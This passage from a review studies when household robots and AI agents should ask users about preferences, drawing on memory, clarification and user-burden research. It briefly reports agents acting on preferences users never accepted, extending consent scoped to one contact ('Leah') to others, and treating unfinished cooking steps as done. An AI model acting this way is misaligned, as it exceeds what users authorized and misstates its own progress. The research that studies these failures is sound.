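A robot may also remember a preference that the user never had. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors. The user ignored the suggestion and asked when their passport expired, but a memory system recorded that the user preferred author-read audiobooks. When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four language models tested with that memory followed the supposed preference without checking.

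To test whether agents can tell accepted suggestions from ignored ones, Chen and colleagues wrote pairs of conversation histories that differed only in whether the user had accepted a suggestion. An agent got a pair right if it acted on the accepted suggestion and asked about the ignored one. Agents with ordinary memory systems got at most 23% of pairs right. When two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, saved ignored suggestions to memory, they recorded 86% to 100% of them as facts about the user or as confirmed information.

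The synthetic histories clearly distinguished accepting a suggestion from ignoring it, but real users are vaguer. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, the researchers found that people accepted 41.3% of suggestions only implicitly and did not respond to another 24.3%. A robot that required an explicit yes would ask about many arrangements its user had already accepted.

A household robot can make the same error without any conversation. Suppose it guesses that the blue mug belongs in the left-hand cupboard, puts it there, and finds it there the next morning. If it counts this as evidence of the user's habit, each guess will make it more confident in the next. The method of Shah and colleagues, which infers preferences from how people have left a room, can run into this problem once the robot starts tidying. The robot should leave its own placements out of the evidence until a person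 has used the mug and put it back in the same cupboard.

Chen and colleagues address this with a ledger that records who proposed an arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. The agent has to check the ledger before any consequential action. With one memory system, this reduced unauthorized actions from 44% to 8% for one model and from 30% to 9% for another.

Recording the scope of a preference matters because users often accept only part of a suggestion. In one test, the assistant proposed turning on video for future calls, and the user agreed "for calls with Leah only". Three of the four models later set up a video call with someone else, although they had access to the whole conversation.

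### Residents who want different things

PAHF keeps separate notes for each person. That works for drinks, because each resident can have their own, but not for shared scissors that one resident hangs on a hook and the other keeps in a drawer. A robot that stores the latest correction without noting who gave it will treat a correction from the other resident as a change of preference. The limit of one mistake per change could then still allow a mistake every day.

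*MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests how memories mislead AI agents, includes cases where an agent applies one user's preference to other people or to a shared decision. To avoid this, the robot has to record whose preference it has stored, and it still needs a way to choose between residents' preferences.

*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) proposes a way for a robot to handle conflicting preferences. Each user can be for an option, against it or indifferent. If these attitudes conflict, the robot weighs the users' arguments and selects a winner. Allowing for indifference is useful because someone who always puts the scissors in the drawer may not mind finding them on the hook. But weighing arguments could favour residents who argue well and disadvantage children or people who would rather avoid a dispute.

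The robot could instead choose the place that causes the least total inconvenience. If leaving the scissors in the drawer delays one resident by two minutes and hanging them on the hook delays the other by half a minute, it should use the hook. But the robot learns about inconvenience largely from complaints, so the resident who complains more will tend to get their way. For shared objects, it would be fairer to ask once when both residents are present and record what they agree on.

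*COMMET* (2025) deals with a more immediate conflict, in which a second person gives a home robot a command while it is still carrying out the first person's command. The system uses past cases to predict how its user would want to resolve the conflict, but this doesn't settle which resident counts as the user.

*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) studies conflicts between values such as safety and privacy. These mostly differ from household preferences such as where to keep scissors, but one result is relevant to both. The researchers told ten models used in robotics to prioritize a particular value. When this conflicted with a model's usual choice, the models followed the instruction only 13% to 25% of the time, roughly as often as if they had chosen at random. A robot running on such a model might record the residents' agreement correctly and then fail to act on it. Training on similar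 examples can help, and it raised one small model's rate in these cases from 18% to 78%.

### What to record and when to ask again

A more careful memory system would record the reason for each entry and when it applies. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write records with four parts: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. The scope can show that an order for oat milk was for one delivery only. The status can be active, superseded by a newer preference, or retracted, meaning the user has asked the assistant to stop using the claim.

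On a benchmark of 5,000 questions, two agents were 1.3 and 1.9 percentage points more accurate with these records than with plain notes. In smaller tests, the labels helped when a newer preference had replaced an old one, and each agent chose correctly in nine cases out of ten. When the user had withdrawn a preference, one agent chose correctly in only one case out of ten and the other in only two, although the records marked every withdrawal.

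Labeling a preference as retracted is therefore not enough if the language model can ignore the label. In a robot, ordinary software could remove retracted preferences before the model plans the task. The robot would still need to remember the withdrawal, or it might relearn the same preferences from old observations. And because the robot won't know from a withdrawal what the user wants instead, it should usually ask the next time the choice comes up.

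Keeping the user's own words helps preserve the scope of a preference. In the experiments on skipped confirmations, agents that received the original conversation took unsafe actions much less often than those that relied on their own notes, at least when the task involved a single action. When agents carried out a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed, the conversation could be as misleading as the notes.

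Entries also need some sign of their age. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) follows one simulated user whose food tastes changed. A memory that kept a running summary crossed out spicy food and pork when the user gave them up. A memory that searched past records for text similar to the current request had no way to give outdated records less weight. HabitusMem cites the numbers of the messages that support a claim, which shows their order but not how long ago the user sent them. With dates, a robot could lower its estimate of p as an entry gets older.

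The robot could then work out when to ask again. Suppose a user changes the mug's place about once a year and never corrects the robot, and, as before, a mistake wastes 2 minutes and a question takes a quarter of a minute. If the robot puts the mug away every evening and asks again every n evenings, the questions take about 91/n minutes a year. On average, the robot misplaces the mug (n − 1)/2 times between the change and the next question, which wastes about n − 1 minutes a year. The total is lowest when n is about 10, at roughly 18 minutes a year. A robot that never asked again would waste 2 minutes every evening after the change.

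If the user corrects one mistake in five, the robot makes an average of five mistakes each time a preference changes, which waste 10 minutes in total. In that case, it should wait for the correction rather than ask on a schedule. It can do even better by looking for signs of a change. If it finds the mug beside the sofa three mornings in a row, or a new baby has changed the household's routine, it has a reason to ask that evening.

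## Whether asking first gives people what they want

The calculations so far assume that a robot does the right thing once the user answers its question. In practice, it may ask about something that doesn't matter, or learn what the user wants and then fail to do it. The breakfast tasks in ADAPT, the benchmark Patel and colleagues published in 2025, can be used to measure how much asking helps.

### Breakfast for sixteen simulated users

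ADAPT runs entirely in text. The agent, a language model that chooses one action at a time, receives a list of the rooms and furniture in a house and one of eight tasks, such as "Prepare omelette for breakfast". It must search the cupboards and fridge to find out what food there is, then chop, mix, heat and serve by writing commands. A house contains 162 movable objects on average, often including several kinds of milk, tea and bread. The agent can also ask the user a question in its own words at any point.

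Another language model plays the user, using a list of 10 to 19 preferences. It answers questions about these briefly, but if the agent asks where something is, it tells the agent to look for it. The users' preferences often conflict. Three of the sixteen users want the cereal in the bowl before the milk, three want the milk first, and ten have no stated preference about the order. An agent that always started with the cereal would be wrong for three users, and one that always asked about the order would ask ten users needlessly.

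The score is the preference satisfaction rate, p₊/(p₊ + p₋), where p₊ is the number of applicable preferences that the finished breakfast satisfies and p₋ is the number it violates. When the agent leaves out part of the task, every preference about that part counts as violated, so an agent that never makes the tea can score at most 50% with a user who has three preferences about tea and three about toast. The rate therefore measures how well the agent cooks as well as how well it knows the user. It also gives every preference the same weight. Serving ordinary eggs to a vegan counts no more than leaving the berries off the plate, although most vegans would put L much higher for the eggs.

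### Never asking and always asking

Patel and colleagues ran all the agents they compared on Llama 3.1-70B, a language model from 2024, so every figure would probably be higher with a current model. They trained some of the agents with twelve of the users, then tested those agents with the same twelve and with the other four. They rotated the groups until each user had been among the four.

| Agent | Preferences satisfied, familiar users | Preferences satisfied, new users | Questions per breakfast |
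|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Free to ask, no training | 34.7% | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Trained to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 44.1% | 42.9% | About 10 |
| Asks before every action | 52.1% | 50.8% | About 22 |
| Knows every preference in advance | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

The agent that never asked had to rely on poor defaults. They satisfied about 44% as many preferences as an agent with full knowledge, which itself satisfied only 65.5%. That 44% is far below the 87.5% threshold for putting away a mug without asking, under the earlier assumptions.

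Permission to ask made only a small difference, because the untrained agent rarely used it. Other models also tend not to ask. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave language models planning puzzles in which the user had goals the models hadn't been told about. None of the models asked a question without being told to, although the prompts did request an answer. Models instructed to ask identified the hidden goals much better in some kinds of puzzle, but not in all.

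Asking before every action nearly doubled the satisfaction rate, but few users would accept the time it takes. At 15 seconds each, 22 questions take five and a half minutes. About 5.5 preferences bear on each breakfast, so an improvement of 22 percentage points means roughly 1.2 more satisfied preferences. The user spends more than four minutes answering questions for each one.

### Why always asking leaves half the preferences unmet

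Even after 22 questions, the agent failed to satisfy about 49% of new users' preferences. The agent that knew every preference in advance still failed to satisfy 34.5%, so better answers could have recovered only about 15 of the 49 percentage points, less than a third.

The rest came from failures to carry out the task. Patel and colleagues describe runs in which an agent with full knowledge fetched the butter and toasted the bread but never buttered the toast. The simulation also lets the agent name whatever it makes, and these names sometimes led it to treat an unfinished step as done. For example, an agent that names a plain slice "buttered toast" may carry on as if it had added the butter. Asking more questions wouldn't help with either problem. A user who has just told a robot that they want butter may well be more annoyed by dry toast than one who was never asked.

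The missing 15 points have more to do with which questions the agent asked. It had to ask something before every action, so it often asked about the state of the kitchen, such as "Is the stove set to medium heat?" It could have checked this itself, and it learned nothing about the user's tastes from the answer. Six well-chosen questions, each about one preference, would have been enough to cover the preferences relevant to a typical breakfast.

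### Training a model to ask

Patel and colleagues developed Reflection-DPO alongside the benchmark to train a model to detect when it lacks information. The method uses two copies of the same language model, a teacher that receives the user's preferences and a student that doesn't.

1. The student attempts a breakfast. At each step, the teacher proposes the action it would have taken.
2. Where the two differ, the student sees both actions and suggests a question that might have led it to the teacher's choice. If the teacher added almonds to the cereal, the question might be about toppings.
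3. The method calculates how much the question raises the probability that the student would choose the teacher's action. If the increase is large enough, the question becomes the desired response for that step. Otherwise the desired response is the teacher's action, unless the student finds that action very improbable, in which case the method discards the step.
4. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, then makes the desired response more likely than the student's original one.

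When the researchers skipped the second step and trained the student only on the teacher's actions, the student satisfied only 16.5% of new users' preferences, far fewer than the agent that never asked. The teacher already knows the user's preferences and never needs to ask, so a student that copies it probably learns to act as if it knew them too. A robot trained on recordings of people working in their own kitchens could learn the same fault, because those people don't need to ask where the plates go.

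With all four steps, the agent asked more questions of users who had more relevant preferences. It tended to start with a general question, such as whether the user wanted toppings, and then ask a more specific one, such as which nuts. But the training did not penalize questions, and the agent asked four or five more questions than the user had relevant preferences.

### Working out what an answer is worth

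Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used ADAPT to test REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), a method that requires no training. REVOIR estimates how much an answer would improve the breakfast and asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

1. **Candidate intents.** A language model lists what this user might want and gives each possibility a weight according to how well it fits the conversation so far. The most successful version keeps 16 separate statements, such as "prefers butter over oil", each with its own probability.
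2. **The value of acting.** The model writes a plan for the breakfast, predicts the state of the kitchen afterwards, and judges which of the possible preferences the plan would satisfy. Likelier preferences count for more.
3. **The value of asking.** The model writes three candidate questions. For each one it imagines four users who fit its current beliefs, simulates their answers, updates the probabilities and plans again. A question is worth the average value of these revised plans, minus its cost.
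4. **The comparison.** If the best question is worth more than acting now, REVOIR asks it and starts again with the real answer. If not, it makes the breakfast.

Let w_i be the weight of possible intent θ_i, and G(plan, θ_i) how well the plan would serve a user with that intent. Then

V_act = the sum over i of w_i × G(plan, θ_i)

V_ask = the average of V_act after each simulated answer − c.

Suppose a user asks for coffee with milk, and the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the user wanting oat milk and 0.3 to dairy milk. The right milk is worth 1, the wrong milk is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Pouring oat milk without asking has an expected value of 0.7. If the robot asks "Oat or dairy?", the user says oat in 70% of the simulated conversations and dairy in 30%, and the robot can pour the right milk in both cases. Asking is therefore worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the robot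 should ask.

The result is different for a poor question, such as "Do you take milk?" Both kinds of user would say yes, so the probabilities would stay at 0.7 and 0.3. The value of asking would be 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, which is lower than the value of pouring the oat milk. The same calculation would rule out the question about the stove.

Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) found in *Act or Clarify?* that people responding to requests such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" were more inclined to ask first when the request was ambiguous or a mistake would have worse consequences.

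### What REVOIR achieved on ADAPT

REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of familiar users' preferences and 56.0% of new users', compared with 44.1% and 42.9% for Reflection-DPO. It asked about two questions per breakfast, a fifth as many. It also satisfied about 6 percentage points more preferences than the agent that asked before every action.

For these results, the researchers gave REVOIR the full preference lists of twelve users as examples. When it served a familiar user, one of those lists was that user's own, though it wasn't labeled as such. The other agents had no such lists during the test. Without the lists, REVOIR satisfied 51.5% of familiar users' preferences and 49.5% of new users', almost the same as the agent that always asks. The examples therefore explain its lead over that agent, but REVOIR still needed only two questions instead of 22.

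How REVOIR represented its beliefs mattered as much as its rule for asking. In another version, each candidate intent was a complete user profile rather than a single statement. Without examples, this version satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, about as many as the untrained agent, even though it used the same rule and asked about as many questions. A robot needs a good list of what might matter to the user to work out which question is most valuable.

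Two questions can't cover five or six preferences unless the answers reveal several at once, so REVOIR must also have guessed well. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did not test a version that never asked, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the answers and how much from more careful guessing.

REVOIR's penalty for each question was 0.0005, or a twentieth of a percentage point of preference satisfaction, because the agents it was compared with had no penalty for asking. With a penalty that small, a robot should keep asking as long as it expects almost any improvement. Yet REVOIR stopped after two questions, when full knowledge of new users' preferences could have added another 9.5 points. One possible reason is that it looks only one question ahead. "Would you like anything on your cereal?" may not improve the plan much by itself, even if a follow-up question about nuts would.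 The low number of questions is therefore weak evidence of how REVOIR would behave if the penalty reflected the time a question takes from the user.

REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before it started, while the other agents could ask as they worked. It couldn't open the fridge, find both oat and almond milk, and then ask which to use. This probably lowered its score. A real user might still prefer to get the questions up front, since they could answer two and leave the kitchen. The simulated users always had time to answer and never lost patience, so the benchmark can't measure when people would stop replying.

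### A household without commands

Another simulated experiment found that asking helps but that asking more often isn't always better. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) placed a robot in three-dimensional homes with ten simulated people for five or nine days at a time. The robot received no commands. Once an hour it saw what a person had begun to do, inferred what help they would need, and either helped or asked first. Robots that could ask generally identified the right help more often than those that couldn't, especially in the more open-ended tasks. Some of this advantage was built in, because asking always gave the robot the correct answer.

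He and colleagues measured efficiency by dividing the share of correct decisions by one plus the number of questions per decision. This is a demanding standard. If a robot raises its accuracy from 60% to 80% by asking one question for every two decisions, its score falls from 0.60 to 0.80/1.5, or 0.53. An agent that had seen two worked examples of when to ask was very accurate, but it asked more often than any other agent. Two agents trained to decide when to ask achieved a better balance between accuracy and number of questions. One of them asked when its estimated probability that a question was needed exceeded the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for a mistake, which is equivalent to the threshold p = 1 − c/L. The efficiency score treats all questions as equally burdensome and all mistakes as equally bad.

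### When the user can correct the result

An ADAPT episode ends when the agent declares the breakfast finished, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent should ask less when the user can correct it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues studied this with ambiguous factual questions rather than a robot task. For example, "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" has different answers for the 1947 and 1994 films. The simulated user had a particular meaning in mind. In one version of the test, the assistant's first answer ended the conversation, while in the other the user could correct the assistant up to five times.

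When corrections are possible, REVOIR adds their expected benefit to the value of acting. In the coffee example, suppose a correction, counting the wasted milk, reduces the value of the outcome by 0.2, and the second cup is always right. Pouring oat milk without asking is then worth 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.94, compared with 0.9 for asking, so the robot should pour. If a correction reduced the value by more than 1/3, the robot should ask.

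REVOIR adapted in this way when it used the small model Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers tried seven limits on how much the user was willing to read and write. At each one, letting the user make corrections roughly halved the number of questions, while the answers became slightly more accurate. At a middle setting, questions fell from 3.95 to 1.73 per conversation and the user made 1.34 corrections, so the user had to step in 3.07 times instead of 3.95. The total rose only at the strictest limit, from 1.94 to 2.24.

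An ordinary agent that used the same model and wrote out its reasoning before each step asked more questions when the user could correct it, 4.45 instead of 3.80. It did so even though it had been told it could answer sooner and rely on the user's feedback. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, asked few questions to begin with and, with most methods, almost stopped asking when corrections were available.

REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the weight of its most likely interpretation, which assumes that every dissatisfied user will speak up. If only half did, the robot should ask about the milk after all. Real people may well complain less than the simulated ones. Volunteers who read 89 of the conversations would have accepted 10 of the 18 final answers that the simulated user had rejected. Several of those answers conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant, so people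 may also let real mistakes pass.

A text answer can also cover several interpretations, whereas a robot that made coffee every possible way would waste most of it. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered immediately with some reasoning, it often listed the actors from every version of a film, and it scored higher than the methods that asked questions.

### Whether more reasoning leads to better questions

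A more capable planner won't necessarily ask more questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort on the same factual questions. Above the low setting, it rarely asked for clarification, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. They suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer, not to check whether it had understood the question. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in programming, where most models asked fewer questions than the task required. Extended thinking could improve the code, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions with it.

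More reasoning did help in web research. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) reports that raising the reasoning effort of Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro from medium to high increased its score for recognizing ambiguities from 37.2% to 47.3%. The difference may be that search results can reveal an ambiguity, such as two people sharing a name, and a model that studies the results longer is more likely to notice it. Likewise, a robot that reasons carefully about a fridge with both oat and dairy milk may realize that it has to choose, but it still has to find out which one the user takes in coffee.

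## What questions, wrong guesses and corrections cost the user

The household formula has so far used assumed times, such as a quarter of a minute for a question and two minutes for a misplaced mug. Studies with people suggest that time alone is a poor measure of how much either burdens the user. Someone may resent a question that takes five seconds to answer, or welcome one that interrupts them.

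### Questions during and after a task

*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of teaching a household robot about a person's belongings. Its 18 participants, aged 19 to 33, wore smart glasses that shared their view with the robot while they tidied five objects at a time in a laboratory furnished as a home. In one round, they decided what to tell the robot. In another, the robot asked questions after they had finished. In a third, it asked while they were handling the objects, for instance what they usually drank from the cup they were holding. In both rounds with questions, the robot could ask up to three about each object. After each round, participants rated several burdens from 1 to 7, where 7 was the heaviest.

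| | User-led teaching | Questions afterwards | Questions during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Keeping track of what the robot still needed to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall how they had handled an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Questions asked during the task scored highest for interruption, but the differences between the three rounds were not statistically significant. A direct comparison of questions asked during the task with those asked after it just reached significance, but the researchers treated it as exploratory. Overall workload hardly differed.

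The clearest result was that the robot's questions spared people from working out what information it lacked. One participant hadn't thought of explaining which cups were for which drinks until the robot asked. If a robot doesn't ask, a user who wants it to learn has to guess what to tell it. The household formula leaves out this effort because it assumes that a robot that doesn't ask places no burden on the user until it makes a mistake.

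Participants who answered afterwards had to remember what they had done, and one went back to the table to look at an object before replying. Another said that during the task "the thing is right in my hand". Others preferred to finish first and answer somewhere comfortable. The system was also slow at times, and one participant had moved on to other objects while it was still asking about the first.

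How much a question burdens the user therefore depends on what they are doing. A robot that needs to find out where the blue mug belongs will burden its owner least if it asks while the owner is putting the mug away, before anyone has told the robot to do it. But the participants had come to the laboratory to teach a robot, and each attended a single session. Someone making breakfast before work might be less tolerant. Hu and colleagues also didn't check whether the answers were accurate or would have made the robot more useful.

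### Timing, distance and wording

An earlier experiment found that a robot's questions made it seem less helpful even when they did almost no measurable harm. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023) had 30 students walk to one of four workstations while remembering ten words. A robot fetched the pen they would need there and asked them where they were going. The researchers tried 15 combinations of distance (from 1.2 to 5 metres), timing (at the start or midway) and wording.

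Participants remembered about 75% of the words whether or not the robot asked a question. They rated the robot less helpful when it asked, at every distance, at both times and with every wording, though often by less than one point out of five. Timing had no significant effect on how distracting they found it. They found it significantly more distracting only when it asked from 5 metres away or asked the open question "What station are you going to?" instead of a yes-or-no question. The robot spoke at the same volume throughout, so people may have found it harder to hear from 5 metres.

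The comparison has some weaknesses. Every participant did the trial without a question first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the later ratings. Participants were also asked to rate how distracting the question was and how useful their information had been, which made little sense after a trial with no question. A hidden operator steered the robot to the right pen whatever the person answered, so the ratings reflect questions that interrupted people but never improved the result.

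In *ProCompNav*, Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the wording and timing of questions in two online studies of 20 people each. Participants looked at a picture of a piece of furniture and answered questions from an imaginary robot that was searching for it. All 20 people in the first study preferred yes-or-no questions to typing an answer. However, they had to answer only 13 yes-or-no questions, compared with 27 open ones, so some may have just liked having fewer questions.

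In the second study, three yes-or-no questions arrived either together, after a wait of nearly three minutes, or about a minute apart. Participants could do other work while they waited. Fourteen preferred to get the questions together. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine.

This result seems to conflict with the popularity of questions during the task in EgoAsk, but those questions were about the object in the person's hand. In the online study, the questions had nothing to do with the person's other work, so each one required them to shift their attention. A robot should probably wait until its owner is off the phone to ask about the laundry, but ask about a pan while they are cooking with it.

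The task also affects when people ask about preferences. In *Task Matters* (Hu, Hou and colleagues, 2025), one person in each of 14 pairs did two household tasks to suit the other, whose preferences they could learn only by asking. When organizing a fridge, nine of the 14 began by asking about preferences and then asked mainly about other things, such as where items should go. When mixing cocktails, ten kept returning to preferences as they worked. A robot could likewise ask how someone groups their food before it unpacks the shopping, but ask whether to adjust a drink after making it. However, the researchers didn't record how the other person felt about answering the questions.

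### People who depend on the robot

Someone who can't lift a fork may find it tiring to answer a robot's questions, yet care a great deal about how it feeds them. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for deciding when a feeding robot should ask for help picking up unfamiliar food. The method predicts how much work a question will be for the user and weighs this against the expected benefit. To train the predictive model, the researchers collected data online from 14 people with mobility limitations, 3 occupational therapists who simulated such limitations, and 89 people without them.

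The method balanced success and workload better than always asking or never asking. It also adjusted its questions for people with mobility limitations, because questions caused them a higher workload. Designers who measured c only with able-bodied volunteers would underestimate it for some of the people who most need the robot, and the robot would ask those people too many questions.

But people who find questions tiring don't necessarily want the robot to take over. *Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) describes research in which a small group of patients used an assistive robot for everyday tasks, either controlling it manually or letting it work automatically. The patients preferred manual control, even though it required more effort and was not significantly faster. Their satisfaction hardly depended on the robot's performance under manual control, but was very sensitive to its errors in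 automatic mode. If the same is true when a robot guesses a user's preferences, the user will mind getting the wrong mug more when the robot guessed than when they chose it themselves. L would then include some annoyance at not having been asked.

Patience with errors may also depend on how much help someone needs. In their study of robot-assisted feeding, *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) found signs that people with less limited mobility expected the robot to perform better. A mistake might therefore disappoint someone who needs little help, while someone who needs more would forgive it, so a single pair of values for c and L would not suit both.

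### Whether people correct a wrong guess

How far a robot can rely on corrections, as REVOIR does, depends on how often people make them. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (Terashima, Yano and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real people, using a robot that took orders and served customers in a mock restaurant. In one experiment, customers could not correct the robot. In another, different customers could press a tablet button to signal that something had gone wrong, and a language model then worked out the likely mistake and planned again.

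The robot completed 21 of 38 tasks (55%) without the button and 43 of 50 (86%) with it. Only eight of those 43 successes depended on the button. If those eight had failed, the robot would still have completed 70% of the tasks, so about half the improvement must have had another cause, such as easier orders or chance.

Customers pressed the button only eight times. If each rescue took one press, nobody pressed it during any of the seven tasks that failed. On that assumption, customers corrected 8 of 15 failures (53%), well below the 80% at which acting on a default for the mug burdened the user no more than asking did. Terashima and colleagues observed that some users, especially young children, didn't press the button when the robot failed, and that others didn't notice the failure.

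People could easily report a smaller share of errors at home. The customers were watching the robot closely at an event and waiting for something they had just ordered. The failures were also mostly obvious errors, such as mishearing an order or picking up the wrong object. Someone who finds a mug on the wrong shelf the next morning has less reason to report it, and may just take the mug.

People seem to want the option of correcting a robot. Customers without the button gave an average of 4.5 out of 5 when asked if they had wanted to give further instructions or point out failures. Average anxiety about the robot's behaviour was 3.1 without the button and 2.2 with it. So few people pressed the button that the researchers think having it was reassuring in itself. This is plausible, but the robot also failed less often in the experiment with the button, which would have made customers less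 anxious.

Being available to correct a robot also takes attention. *Robots That Take Initiative* lists supervising a robot the user doesn't trust as one of the burdens of living with it. If the user has to watch for 15 seconds to be sure of noticing a misplaced mug, letting the robot act takes as much of the user's attention as answering a question, even when the robot puts the mug in the right place.

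### Why silence is poor evidence of approval

When a robot moves an object without being asked, the simulated resident in *Robots That Take Initiative* can leave it there, put it back, or take it straight to where it will be needed next. A language model, instructed to save the resident effort, makes the choice. The resident should put an object back only if leaving it would do harm, as with raw steak in a cupboard, or if the resident has no foreseeable use for it. If the robot has put a plate in the cupboard and the resident will soon need it on the table, the resident carries it directly to the table.

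A resident who doesn't undo a move may like the new place, may not care, or may have decided that moving the object twice isn't worth the trouble. Real people may also fail to notice, as some customers did in the restaurant. A robot that takes every uncorrected move as approval will count all of these as agreement.

Suppose the default suits 90% of users and one in five of the others would correct it. If a particular user doesn't correct the robot, the probability that the default suits them rises only from 0.90 to 0.92. More evenings without a correction may barely raise it further, because a user who didn't bother to mention the mug on Monday probably won't mention it on Tuesday.

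The earlier calculation for ten uses of a default assumed a separate 20% chance that the user would correct each mistake, and acting took 0.89 minutes of the user's time on average. If instead one user in five corrects the first mistake and the rest never do, a wrong default leads to an average of 8.2 mistakes, and acting takes 1.64 minutes. Asking once still takes a quarter of a minute. For acting to take less time than asking, about 97% of users would have to correct the first mistake, whereas under the earlier assumption an 80% chance of correction per mistake was enough.

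People's next actions are better evidence than their silence. GAP, the robot program presented alongside the simulated resident, estimates how acceptable a placement is from how often the resident builds on it instead of undoing it. If the robot sets out a bowl and the resident pours cereal into it, the robot has some reason to set out the bowl again. This evidence is imperfect, since a person trying to save effort will use a bowl wherever it is. The robot would learn more by seeing where the person puts the bowl after washing it.

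Corrections can also become a large part of the user's work. STREAK, an earlier method that predicts which objects a person will move next, did well when researchers compared its predictions with recorded behaviour. When the simulated resident could respond, undoing its mistakes took more moves than it saved, and the difference was 160% of the resident's normal number of moves. GAP saved a net 17.7% of the resident's normal moves, but nearly 12% of those moves became harder because an object wasn't where the resident expected it. These robots acted without any command, so a robot that only fills gaps in a request should cause less trouble.

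The simulated resident leaves objects in place because it was instructed to save effort, so its behaviour is an assumption about people rather than evidence. The researchers say studies with real users should still test this assumption. The restaurant experiment shows that people let some failures pass, but it lasted only as long as an order. Neither study measures how often people at home correct a robot that uses the wrong cupboard, get used to its choice, or move the mug themselves without saying anything.

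### Whether people value being asked

So far, a question has been useful only because the answer might prevent a mistake. But people may also value making the choice themselves, even when the robot would have guessed correctly. Let v be what having the choice is worth to the user. Asking then has a net cost of c − v, and the robot should act only if

p > 1 − (c − v)/L.

If v is 0.1 minutes, the threshold for the mug rises from 0.875 to 0.925. If v is as large as c, the robot should ask even when it is certain of the answer. That could be right for a birthday dinner menu, because choosing is part of the pleasure.

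Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, found that the desire for control depends on the task. They asked 21 people aged 18 to 34 to imagine using four versions of a household robot and rate how much control they would feel they had. On a five-point scale, the researchers' model predicted ratings of 3.4 for a robot the user steers remotely, 2.5 for one that works alone after learning from the user's demonstrations, 1.5 for one that works alone using the manufacturer's program, and about 1.4 for one steered by a professional operator.

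For watering plants and fetching the mail, participants mostly preferred the two robots that worked alone. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly preferred to steer the robot themselves, and they ranked the robot with the manufacturer's program last. So v seems to rise with the stakes, which gives the robot another reason to ask where L is already large. Yang and colleagues also cite studies, including the feeding research by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, in which people preferred less autonomous robots for personal care or looking after others.

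This supports asking questions only indirectly, because the participants were imagining the robots and none of the descriptions mentioned questions. A question also gives the user less control than steering does, because the robot chooses what to ask about. If it asks "Top shelf or bottom shelf?", it has already decided on the cupboard. If it would do the same thing whatever the user said, as the pen-fetching robot did, the question gives the user no control.

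The main objection to asking often is that people don't want to make every choice. One EgoAsk participant found some questions valuable but thought only a few objects needed them, and still preferred to lead the teaching. Another found the many detailed questions disruptive, and a third wanted to be able to pause them when busy. A robot that asks about every object to respect its owner's autonomy takes up time the owner might rather spend on something else. As Sunstein argued about defaults, insisting that people choose can itself be paternalistic.

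Users may get much of the benefit of control without being asked repeated questions. They kept a good deal of their sense of control with the robot that had learned from them, even though it then worked alone. One participant liked being able to teach it, test it and correct it remotely. Someone who has shown a robot where the mugs go has already made the choice, and doesn't lose control when the robot repeats it. Users may still want to do some jobs themselves, as the people interviewed for TAACo did.

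To correct the robot, the user has to know what it has learned. An EgoAsk participant complained that "Okay, I've remembered it" didn't reveal what the robot had remembered. A reply such as "Blue mug, on the desk, weekdays only" would take no longer to say, and the user could correct it immediately.

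## What the three views say about eight household commands

The table below applies each view to eight ordinary commands that the robot is able and permitted to carry out. In the spice example, the robot has just arrived in a home with empty shelves. In the others, it has worked for the user for six months. It knows how they take their coffee, which leftovers they throw out and where they keep their medicines, but it has never salted their soup or washed their wool.

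| Command | Risk and reversibility | Predictability of the default | Knowledge of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the plates away (other plates are already in a cupboard) | Act: plates are easy to move | Act: people keep plates together | Act: the cupboard shows where this household keeps them |
| Shelve the spices in a new home | Act: jars are easy to move | Ask: kitchens differ | Ask: it knows nothing about this user |
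| Pour milk into my coffee | Act: pour a little and offer more | Ask: people take different amounts | Act: pour the usual amount |
| Salt the soup | Act: add a little, since nobody can take salt out | Act: use the amount in the recipe | Ask: it has never salted soup for this user |
| Clear out the leftovers | Ask: nobody will want food back from the bin | Act: most people throw out old food | Act: this user throws food out after three days |
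| Wash my wool jumper | Ask: the wrong wash would ruin it | Act: follow the care label | Ask: it has never washed wool for this user |
| Put the medicines away | Ask: a child might find them, or the user might miss a dose | Ask: households keep them in different places | Act: return them to the usual cabinet |
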